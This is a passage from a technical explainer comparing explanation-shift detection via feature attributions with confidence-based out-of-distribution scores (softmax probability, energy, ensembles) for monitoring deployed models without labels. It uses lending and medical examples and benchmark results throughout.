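# Explanation shift detection versus confidence-based out-of-distribution detection

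## Monitoring a model when the correct answers are missing

Explanation shift detection and confidence-based out-of-distribution detection both monitor a deployed machine-learning model for signs of failure before the correct answers, called labels, are available. Confidence-based detectors track the model's confidence in its outputs. Explanation-based detectors track how much each input feature contributes to those outputs, and raise an alarm when the contributions on new data differ from those on reference data.

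Labels arrive late in lending, where models estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Conventional credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next eight quarters, according to *Credit Scores* (2024), so a lender may wait two years to learn that a borrower was a good risk. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection.

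The inputs can change a lot in that time. In 2020 a pause in payments on US federal student loans turned delinquent loans into current ones on credit reports. Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) reported that the median credit score of borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default rose from 501 to 575 within a year. It also projected large drops for more than nine million borrowers, as delinquencies were about to reappear in 2025. It did not examine whether any lender's model had become less accurate, which a lender could not have checked without labels.

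Changes in a model's feature attributions might reveal a drop in performance that its confidence scores don't. Each attribution measures how much one input feature moved a prediction away from a baseline. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) notes that Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI already offer attribution monitoring as an indicator of possible degradation, but that it remains unclear when this indicator reliably signals a real drop in performance.

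### Kinds of shift

X stands for a model's inputs, Y for the correct answer and f(X) for the model's output. Four terms describe what can differ between reference data and new data.

| Term | What differs | In the lending case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input shift | The distribution of X | Fewer credit files carry a delinquency mark |
| Covariate shift | The distribution of X, while the relation of Y to X stays the same | More high earners apply, and applicants with a given file default as often as before |
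| Concept shift | The relation of Y to X | A recession begins, and applicants with a given file default more often |
| Prediction shift | The distribution of f(X) | Fewer applicants score below the lender's cutoff |

Real events rarely fit just one row. The student-loan pause changed the inputs and coincided with a prediction shift, in which the share of student-loan borrowers with scores under 620 fell from 36.3 percent in 2019 to 28.3 percent in 2024. It probably also brought some concept shift, because files without a delinquency mark now included people who would otherwise have had one. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, but that holds only if a given income still predicts repayment as well as it did. If prices rise along with wages, the relation between income and repayment changes too.

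Concept shift on its own is hard to detect, because a fixed model returns the same outputs and attributions for the same files, whatever the borrowers later do.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate data shift" for a change in how features vary together that leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged. The table uses the more common definition, as does *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021).

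### When a shift is harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on damage, whatever kind of shift caused it. Pick a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model's risk R is its expected loss. A shift is harmful when

$$R_{\text{new}} > R_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where the tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will accept. The choice of tolerance matters. In an experiment on US census data, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) set it to zero, so that any rise in error counted as harm.

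For a model that runs for months, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces $R_{\text{new}}$ with the running risk, the average of the risks in all periods so far. This makes the definition slow to respond. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent on reference data and for the first six months, then jumps to 9 percent, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The running risk does not exceed 6 percent until month nine. A claim that a detector gave early warning is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the warning came before the jump in month seven or before the running risk exceeded the tolerance in month nine.

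Under this definition, the size of a shift does not determine its harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 14 shifts, using pretrained models for tabular data, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on a credit-default dataset and rose by 9.4 points on a census income dataset, so neither shift counted as harmful, but a standard test for changed inputs raised an alarm essentially every time on both.

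Under covariate shift, a model's accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. Suppose a lender's model errs on 5 percent of applicants. If 40 percent of applicants move from one group that the model always gets right to another such group, the error rate stays at 5 percent. If only 6 percent move from a group it always gets right to one it always gets wrong, the error rate rises to 11 percent.

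A data shift can be detectable without an obvious drop in a model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier for 14 conditions using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while average diagnostic performance stayed fairly stable. When the researchers simulated a larger share of patients from particular hospital sites, aggregate scores changed by less than 3 percent, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on how performance is measured.

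A jump in the model's outputs does not show whether the model has deteriorated either. The University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model may have deteriorated, but many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first COVID-19 wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

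### Scoring one input or testing a batch

People use "shift detection" for two tasks. In the first, a detector scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test of whether a single sample x came from the reference distribution or another one. Most work called "out-of-distribution detection" is of this type, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that mainstream work focuses on inputs from classes the model never learned.

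The usual scores come from a classifier's last layer. For each class k the network computes an unbounded number $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The larger, 0.88, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest confidence score.

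In the second task, a detector compares a batch of new data with reference data and gives one verdict for the batch. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, point out that their batch methods cannot decide whether a particular sample is in or out of distribution. The two tasks can give opposite answers. If the share of applicants under 25 doubles, a batch test will find the change even though each applicant looks ordinary. One corrupted file among 10,000 should get a low individual score but will barely change any statistic of the batch.

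Explanation shift is a property of a batch, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a score for one input. A fair comparison requires measuring both at the same level, for instance by testing whether the distribution of MSP over the batch differs from its distribution on reference data.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test evaluates the hypothesis that two datasets came from the same distribution. For a single feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves and computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were identical. For K features, Rabanser and colleagues run K such tests and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at most α.

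Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the test that kept raising alarms in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, compares two sets of data on all features jointly. It adds the average similarity between rows within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between rows from different sets. Shuffling rows between the sets many times shows how large the result gets by chance.

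The classifier two-sample test turns the problem into one of prediction:

1. Mark every reference row 0 and every new row 1.
2. Split each set in half and train a classifier on the first halves to tell 0 from 1.
3. Measure the classifier on the second halves. If the two distributions are identical, it can do no better than chance, which is 50 percent accuracy when the sets are equally large.

The rows need not be raw inputs: Mougan and colleagues build their explanation shift detector by feeding such a classifier attribution vectors.

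All these tests depend heavily on sample size. With 1,000 held-out rows, an accuracy of 55 percent is about three standard deviations above chance. With 100,000 rows, the same is true of 50.5 percent, a difference from chance so small that it may not matter. Small samples can miss a real shift. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000 images it fell below 0.05 at a 40 percent increase, but a small hospital may need months to take that many X-rays.

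### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds. For familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier two-sample test uses it to compare reference rows with new rows. Kore and colleagues used it to evaluate the diagnostic model itself, comparing patients with and without a condition.

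FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to pass 95 percent of familiar inputs, so lower is better. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.30 catches 70 percent of unfamiliar inputs while flagging 5 percent of familiar ones. For batches, Nguyen and colleagues report the share of shifted batches that a detector catches while falsely flagging 5 percent of unshifted ones, so higher is better.

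The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which a detector raises an alarm. It differs from the significance level of a test, which covers only cases where nothing has changed. A two-sample test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm in about 5 percent of those cases, but it can do so far more often when something has changed without causing damage. This is how MMD could raise an alarm on nearly every batch of the credit-default data.

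Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A lender that tests a fresh batch every month at the 5 percent significance level has a 46 percent chance of at least one alarm in a year, even without any shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for continuous use. It bounds the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, and it counts an alarm set off by a harmless shift as false. The test needs labels, although they may arrive late.

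### Feature attributions and the Shapley value

The most common attributions in this literature are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the d features of one input x, and the winnings are the model's prediction for x minus its average prediction.

The calculation needs a value v(K) for every subset K of features: the prediction when the model "knows" only the features in K. A model cannot usually run with features missing, so something has to fill the gaps. Decker and colleagues describe two common choices, a single baseline value or samples from reference data. With samples, which form the background set, v(K) is the average prediction when the features in K keep their values from x and the others take their values from each background row in turn. The Shapley value of feature i is then

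$$\phi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|K|!\,(d-|K|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(K\cup\{i\})-v(K)\bigr],$$

where D is the set of all features. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the prediction moves when feature i joins, and average over all possible orders.

Suppose a lending model uses two yes-or-no features, low income and a late payment. It predicts a default probability of 0.10 with neither, 0.20 with low income only, 0.30 with a late payment only and 0.60 with both. The background set contains four past applicants: two with neither feature, one with low income only and one with a late payment only. The new applicant has both.

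| Features taken from the applicant | Average prediction |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.175 |
| Low income | 0.300 |
| Late payment | 0.375 |
| Both | 0.600 |

Low income adds 0.125 if it comes first (0.300 − 0.175) and 0.225 if it comes second (0.600 − 0.375), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. The late payment adds 0.200 if it comes first and 0.300 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.250.

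The two values sum to 0.425, the difference between the prediction of 0.600 and the background average of 0.175. This property, called efficiency, holds for every input. If the prediction changes while the background stays fixed, at least one attribution must change too. But the attributions can change without changing the prediction, because efficiency constrains only their sum. Two applicants can therefore have the same default probability, and hence the same MSP, with quite different attributions.

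A second property is that a feature the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero, because adding it never changes the prediction. If the lender's files also contain a phone number that the model ignores, a change in phone numbers would trigger a sensitive test on the inputs but would not change the attributions.

That guarantee depends on how the gaps are filled. Mougan and colleagues write v(K) as a conditional expectation, the average prediction among people who share the known values. Suppose the ignored feature is postcode, which is correlated with income. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected income, and therefore the expected prediction. As a result, the postcode can receive a nonzero value even though the model never uses it. Filling the gaps from background rows, as in the example above, avoids this.

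Shapley values also depend on the background set. Suppose a payment pause removes the one late payment from the four background files. The applicant and the model stay the same, but the average prediction falls to 0.125, and the Shapley value of the late payment rises from 0.250 to 0.325. If an operator refreshes the background set along with the incoming data, that alone will change the attributions, so monitoring has to keep the background set fixed.

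## Confidence scores: softmax probability, energy and ensembles

Confidence scores need no background set or labels. A detector computes them from outputs the model already produces, so they take little extra computation, but they can reflect only the information in those outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, dates from 2016, and the energy score from 2020. Papers on newer methods mostly use both as baselines.

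### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both inputs that a classifier gets wrong and inputs from outside its training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

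Hendrycks and Gimpel showed empirically that maximum softmax probability (MSP) can rank inputs well even though it is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. The estimate is poor because the exponential function in softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier's average confidence was 91 percent. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, so MSP still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

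For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, MSP separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93, and familiar images from photos of unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worst on a subtle shift, from *Wall Street Journal* text to weblogs. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Journal* had an average confidence of 93 percent on the weblogs, and MSP separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

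### Energy and the maximum logit

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Take one input with logits (4, 1, 0) and another with logits (1, −2, −3). The second set is 3 lower throughout, so the differences are the same and both inputs have an MSP of 0.936. The energy score also reflects the overall level:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The score is 4.07 for the first input and 1.07 for the second, where higher means more familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score for this purpose. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy, and includes a temperature parameter, which is 1 here.

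Liu and colleagues argue that the score tracks how common an input is. In an energy-based model, the probability density of an input is proportional to $e^{S(x)}$, and training raises the logit of the correct class, which should raise S for inputs like the training data. There is a gap in this argument. The usual training loss for an input with correct class y is

$$-\log p_y = S(x) - z_y.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so training does not directly determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on. Only experiments can show whether familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones.

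In the first experiments, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar image and a photo of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six unfamiliar datasets, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 0.51 to 0.33. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

A simpler score, the maximum logit, also keeps the level. It is 4 for the first input above and 1 for the second.

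For a model with a single output, the energy score adds no information beyond the predicted probability. A lending model that outputs only the log-odds z of default is equivalent to a classifier with logits z and 0. Its energy score is $\log(1+e^z)$, which equals $-\log(1-p)$, where p is the probability of default. The score rises with p, so the riskiest applicants would count as the most in-distribution.

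### The best score depends on the network

MSP, energy and the maximum logit differ in how they treat the logits of the other classes, as Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*. Write m for the maximum logit. Then

$$\log \text{MSP} = m - S, \qquad S = \log\Bigl(e^{m} + \sum_{\text{other } k} e^{z_k}\Bigr).$$

When the maximum logit m is fixed, higher logits for the other classes lower MSP and raise the energy score. For example, an input with logits (4, 3, 3) looks less familiar than one with logits (4, 1, 0) under MSP (0.576 versus 0.936), but more familiar under the energy score (4.55 versus 4.07). Which score works better depends on whether unfamiliar inputs tend to raise or lower those other logits in a particular network.

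Recent benchmarks support this. The table below shows AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photos in 1,000 classes, and tested on unfamiliar images. The figures come from Shijo and colleagues, *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) and *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026).

| Network | Tested by | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50d | Shijo and colleagues | **0.757** | 0.748 | 0.739 |
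| MobileNetV3 | Shijo and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.832 | **0.836** |
| RegNet | Gursoy and Mansard | 0.871 | 0.919 | **0.921** |
| ViT-B/16 | Gursoy and Mansard | **0.798** | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| Swin-T | Gursoy and Mansard | **0.815** | 0.802 | 0.773 |
| ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 0.788 | **0.822** | 0.820 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yang and colleagues | 0.799 | **0.804** | 0.793 |
| Swin-B | Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | **0.852** | 0.840 |

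The order of the scores also varies between tests of the same type of network. Two of the comparisons use ViT-B/16, and a different score comes first in each. For ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues rank MSP last, but *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) ranks it first, at 0.846 against 0.843 for the maximum logit and 0.840 for energy. The papers used different sets of unfamiliar images and may have used differently trained networks, and either difference could change the order.

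The choice of measure can also change which score looks best. MSP had the highest average AUROC of the three scores across the six networks that Shijo and colleagues tested, but also the worst average FPR95. FPR95 is hard to compare between papers because its definition varies. Gursoy and Mansard define it as the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones, which reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the definition used here.

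Even on CIFAR-10, energy no longer has a clear lead. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.880 for MSP and 0.876 for energy when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. When they look very different, MSP scores 0.907 and energy 0.912.

A theorem in Wang and Xiao (2026), *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, implies that no new score can beat MSP on all data. Suppose a new score reverses MSP's ranking of just one pair of inputs. If all familiar data look like the input that MSP ranked higher, and all unfamiliar data look like the other, MSP has an AUROC of 1 and the new score has an AUROC of 0. This happens with energy when the familiar inputs have logits (4, 1, 0) and the unfamiliar ones have logits (4, 3, 3). Swapping the two reverses the result. An operator therefore needs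 some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like to choose between scores.

*VOLTA* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that many scores that are better than MSP at finding unfamiliar inputs are worse than MSP at separating right from wrong predictions. An operator who wants to know whether errors are rising may care more about the second ability.

### Ensemble disagreement

Another approach is to train several models and measure how far they disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a simple recipe for neural networks:

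1. Train several networks, five by default, on the full training set. Start each from different random weights and shuffle the data differently.
2. Run every network on the new input.
3. Average their predicted probabilities.

In experiments with ensembles, training each network on a different random sample of the data made performance worse. An optional step adds training examples with small changes chosen to increase the network's loss.

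Networks in an ensemble tend to give similar answers on inputs that resemble their training data, but their answers can differ on other inputs. In a test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, combining networks improved the uncertainty estimates, especially far from those points.

One common measure of disagreement is mutual information. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. For M networks with outputs $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average output $\bar p$,

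$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}).$$

Suppose one network outputs (0.95, 0.05) and another outputs (0.05, 0.95). Each has an MSP of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats. If both networks had output (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because the outputs would be identical. The MSP of the averaged output is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish disagreement between the networks from ambiguity in the input.

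Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an ensemble measures uncertainty about which class is correct, not whether the input is familiar. As the training set grows, the plausible models become more alike, so they can disagree less even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation to represent many plausible versions of its last layer. Detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of a single model. However, all those versions used features from the same network. Separately trained networks can also learn different features, so their disagreement may shrink more slowly.

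### From scores to batch alarms

An operator monitoring a deployed model has to turn scores for single inputs into a judgment about a batch. One way is to run a two-sample test on the model's outputs, such as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing 1,000 reference outputs with 1,000 new ones.

Whether a test detects a shift can depend on which model output it uses. If a group of applicants moves from a predicted default probability of 0.10 to 0.90, their maximum softmax probability (MSP) stays at 0.90. A test on MSP would therefore miss the change, while a test on the default probability could detect it.

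Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean MSP of the batch. If the mean falls from 0.92 to 0.85, estimated accuracy falls by seven percentage points, which the operator can compare directly with a tolerance for harm. But if the model is overconfident, the estimate will be too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, correct for this on the reference data with a method called average thresholded confidence:

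1. Measure the model's error rate on labeled reference data that it did not train on.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of reference inputs with confidence below it equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate on a new batch as the share of inputs below the same threshold.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 reference inputs wrong, and its 80 least confident predictions have an MSP below 0.62. If 150 of 1,000 new inputs fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 15 percent. This estimate is correct if the number of new predictions below 0.62 equals the number of errors, even if the low-confidence predictions are not the wrong ones. In experiments on image and text datasets, this method's accuracy estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Because the method relies entirely on confidence, it estimates an error rate of zero when all new inputs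 score above 0.62, even if the model gets them wrong.

Confidence-based performance estimation estimates a model's performance from its predicted probabilities, assuming they are calibrated. Its estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. It can also estimate other measures. For example, the expected number of defaults among approved applicants is the sum of their default probabilities.

Let C be the model's confidence in its prediction. The model is calibrated on the new data if, among inputs with confidence c, a share c of its predictions are correct. In that case

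$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{correct} \mid C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[C],$$

so the estimate is exact, apart from random variation in a finite batch. Without calibration, it is off by the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] - \text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[C - P(\text{correct} \mid C)\bigr].$$

Suppose a lender's model gives 600 of 1,000 applicants a default probability of 0.05 and the other 400 a probability of 0.30. It predicts repayment for all of them, so its confidence is 0.95 for the first group and 0.70 for the second.

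| Situation | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference data, calibrated | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The riskier group grows from 400 to 700, still calibrated | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Groups stay the same size, but a recession raises their default rates to 10% and 45% | 85.0% | 76.0% |

Because the recession leaves the model's outputs unchanged, a two-sample test on them and the thresholded estimate would miss the damage too.

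Calibration can also fail under covariate shift. Suppose that in the group with a predicted default probability of 0.30, half the people have a 20 percent chance of defaulting and half have a 40 percent chance. The model is calibrated on that mix. If only the riskier people apply next month, 40 percent of the group will default, even though the relation between inputs and repayment has not changed. The estimated accuracy for the group would still be 70 percent, but the true accuracy would be 60 percent.

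Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on reference data are rarely calibrated on data from a new setting. An operator without recent labels cannot check calibration directly, so even an exact formula may give a wrong answer.

### Why models are confident on unfamiliar inputs

All of these scores can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs if the model gives confident outputs for them. Average confidence may even rise while accuracy falls. This overconfidence has several causes, and energy scores and ensembles help with only some of them.

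#### Neural networks far from the data

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show that these networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

A classifier of this kind is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and its logits are linear functions of the input within each region. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a final region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top two logits then usually keeps growing, which pushes MSP toward 1. For example, if the logits at distance α are 2α and 1.5α, MSP is 0.62 at a distance of 1 and 0.993 at a distance of 10.

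The energy score also fails in this case. It rises from 2.5 to 20, which makes the distant input look far more in-distribution. Energy does help if every logit falls with distance. With logits of −α and −1.5α, MSP still approaches 1 as α grows, but the energy score keeps falling.

An ensemble helps if its members extrapolate toward different classes. If every member has learned that higher incomes mean lower risk, they will all confidently predict low risk for an impossibly high income. This problem is therefore more likely with features that have no upper limit, such as income, than with pixels, which have a fixed range.

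#### Tree models beyond their last threshold

A decision tree splits inputs at thresholds, such as an income of $50,000, and gives the same output to every input in the same final group. A boosted tree model adds the outputs of many trees. If the highest income threshold in any of them is $250,000, every income above that has the same effect on the output.

Suppose a software error records incomes in cents. An applicant who earns $30,000 now appears to earn $3 million, and the model treats this person like an otherwise identical applicant earning just over $250,000. If the model's predicted default probability for that applicant is 2 percent, MSP is 0.98 for both.

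No score based on the output, including energy, can distinguish these two applicants. An ensemble of tree models does little better. Each model's output is constant beyond its last income threshold, so the disagreement between models stops changing once the income has passed all of their thresholds.

#### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary logits

A classifier can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input even if the input is not extreme, because training only requires the classifier to learn the features that separate its classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is given an image of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them, even though it resembles neither animal.

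They tested 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 above 0.60 for MSP, energy, the maximum logit and entropy, so most unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. The problem also appears in text, where a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 0.95 on the SNLI dataset and 0.92 on QNLI. The SNLI result isn't necessarily a failure, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model's confident answers may be correct. QNLI has different labels because it asks whether a sentence answers a question.

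Yang and colleagues explain this geometrically. The last layer of a network computes each logit as the dot product of the feature vector and that class's weight vector. If an unfamiliar input's features differ from those of familiar inputs only in a direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors, the logits don't change, so MSP and energy cannot detect the difference.

The features may still contain the missing information. Yang and colleagues took the part of the feature vector at right angles to the predicted class's weights and compared its direction with the average direction for that class. Adding this comparison to the energy score raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.849 across five combinations of network and training data.

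Xu and Yang point instead to the last layer, where a few weights often contribute most of a logit. An unfamiliar image that strongly activates those few connections gets a high logit and therefore a high energy score. To test this, they trained networks with a limit on how much any one weight could contribute. For unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, energy's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.916 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.8250 to 0.8252 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Dominant weights may therefore explain much of the CIFAR-10 network's overconfidence, but they explain little of the ImageNet network's overconfidence on images of this kind.

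Energy can flag a confident prediction when the overall level of the logits is unusually low, as with the house number. An ensemble can flag one when its members rely on different features, but this is not guaranteed either. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows clothing images that a model trained on handwritten digits classifies with very little uncertainty. The model imitated an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network.

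Familiar inputs can also get low confidence. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several classes, so more than one label could be correct. The scores separated these photos from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6 in a comparison by Li and colleagues. If a batch contained more such photos than usual, average confidence could fall and set off an alarm even with no unfamiliar images. Whether that alarm would be false depends on whether the model also made more mistakes on these photos.

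## Explanation shift: turning attributions into an alarm

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift for a fixed model f. Let S(f, x) be the vector of attributions for an input x, with one number per feature. Computing it for every row of a dataset D gives an explanation distribution, S(f, D). Explanation shift occurs when

$$S(f, D_{\text{new}}) \not\sim S(f, D_{\text{ref}}),$$

which means that the two sets of vectors come from different distributions.

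For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature i is $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $a_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ is its average in the background set. Suppose a late payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, and 20 percent of background applicants have one. The attribution is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 for an applicant with a late payment and 0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.16 for anyone else. If the share of applicants with a late payment rises to 50 percent, a larger share of the attributions equals 0.64, so the explanation distribution shifts.

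This definition does not refer to accuracy. In a 2022 workshop version, Mougan and colleagues proposed explanation shift as a better indicator of falling performance than shifts in inputs or outputs. In the 2025 version, they make the narrower claim that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behavior, and they state explicitly that the method cannot predict a drop in performance.

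### The detector

The detector applies the classifier two-sample test to attribution vectors:

1. Train the model f and set aside reference rows that it did not train on.
2. Compute attributions for the reference rows and the new rows, using the same model and the same background set.
3. Train a second classifier, g, on half of the vectors to tell reference vectors (marked 0) from new ones (marked 1), and measure its AUROC on the other half, where 0.5 is chance.

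Step 1 guards against overfitting. A model's predictions are often more extreme on its training rows than on fresh ones, and attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the background average. If the reference rows came from the training set, g might separate them from new rows even without any shift.

In the late-payment example, the best g can do is rank applicants with a late payment as more likely to be new. In 40 percent of random pairs of one new and one reference applicant (0.5 × 0.8), only the new applicant has a late payment, and in 50 percent the two tie. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

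A classifier trained on the raw inputs would also reach 0.65 here, because each attribution is just a rescaled input. The two tests can differ when the model ignores some of the features that change, or when it combines features.

Mougan and colleagues released the detector as an open-source Python package, skshift. The user supplies both f and g, and the example in the documentation uses XGBoost, a boosted tree model, as f and logistic regression as g. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) also uses this kind of test to check for unequal treatment, by training g to distinguish social groups using their attributions.

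### Setting the threshold

An AUROC slightly above 0.5 can be due to chance, especially in small samples. A permutation test finds the threshold from the data:

1. Shuffle the marks among all the vectors, which breaks any link between the two.
2. Retrain g and record its AUROC on the test half.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the AUROC with the true marks is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled results.

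The attributions stay the same throughout, so only g needs retraining.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) used a permutation test to look for concept shift in fraud data. It trained a classifier to tell training-period rows from later ones, with and without the fraud labels. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, adding the labels should have improved the classifier's accuracy, but they improved it no more than chance would. Unlike the explanation shift detector, this test needs labels.

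The operator can also set the threshold by resampling the reference data. They draw two separate samples, run the detector on them, repeat this many times, and use the 95th percentile of the resulting AUROCs as the threshold. If the two samples come from different past months, the threshold also accounts for ordinary variation between months, which a permutation test does not.

In large batches, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. To avoid alarms over them, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, test whether the distribution of new input data is more than a chosen distance from the reference distribution. An operator could similarly raise an alarm only when the AUROC is clearly above 0.55. This would filter out small shifts but not larger shifts that are harmless, because no particular AUROC corresponds to a given loss of accuracy.

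### Finding the features responsible

If g is a logistic regression, it computes the log-odds that a vector is new as

$$w_0 + \sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature i. A large weight $w_i$ suggests that this feature's attributions help to separate the two datasets. But weights also vary by chance, and when two features have correlated attributions, the weight can fall on either one.

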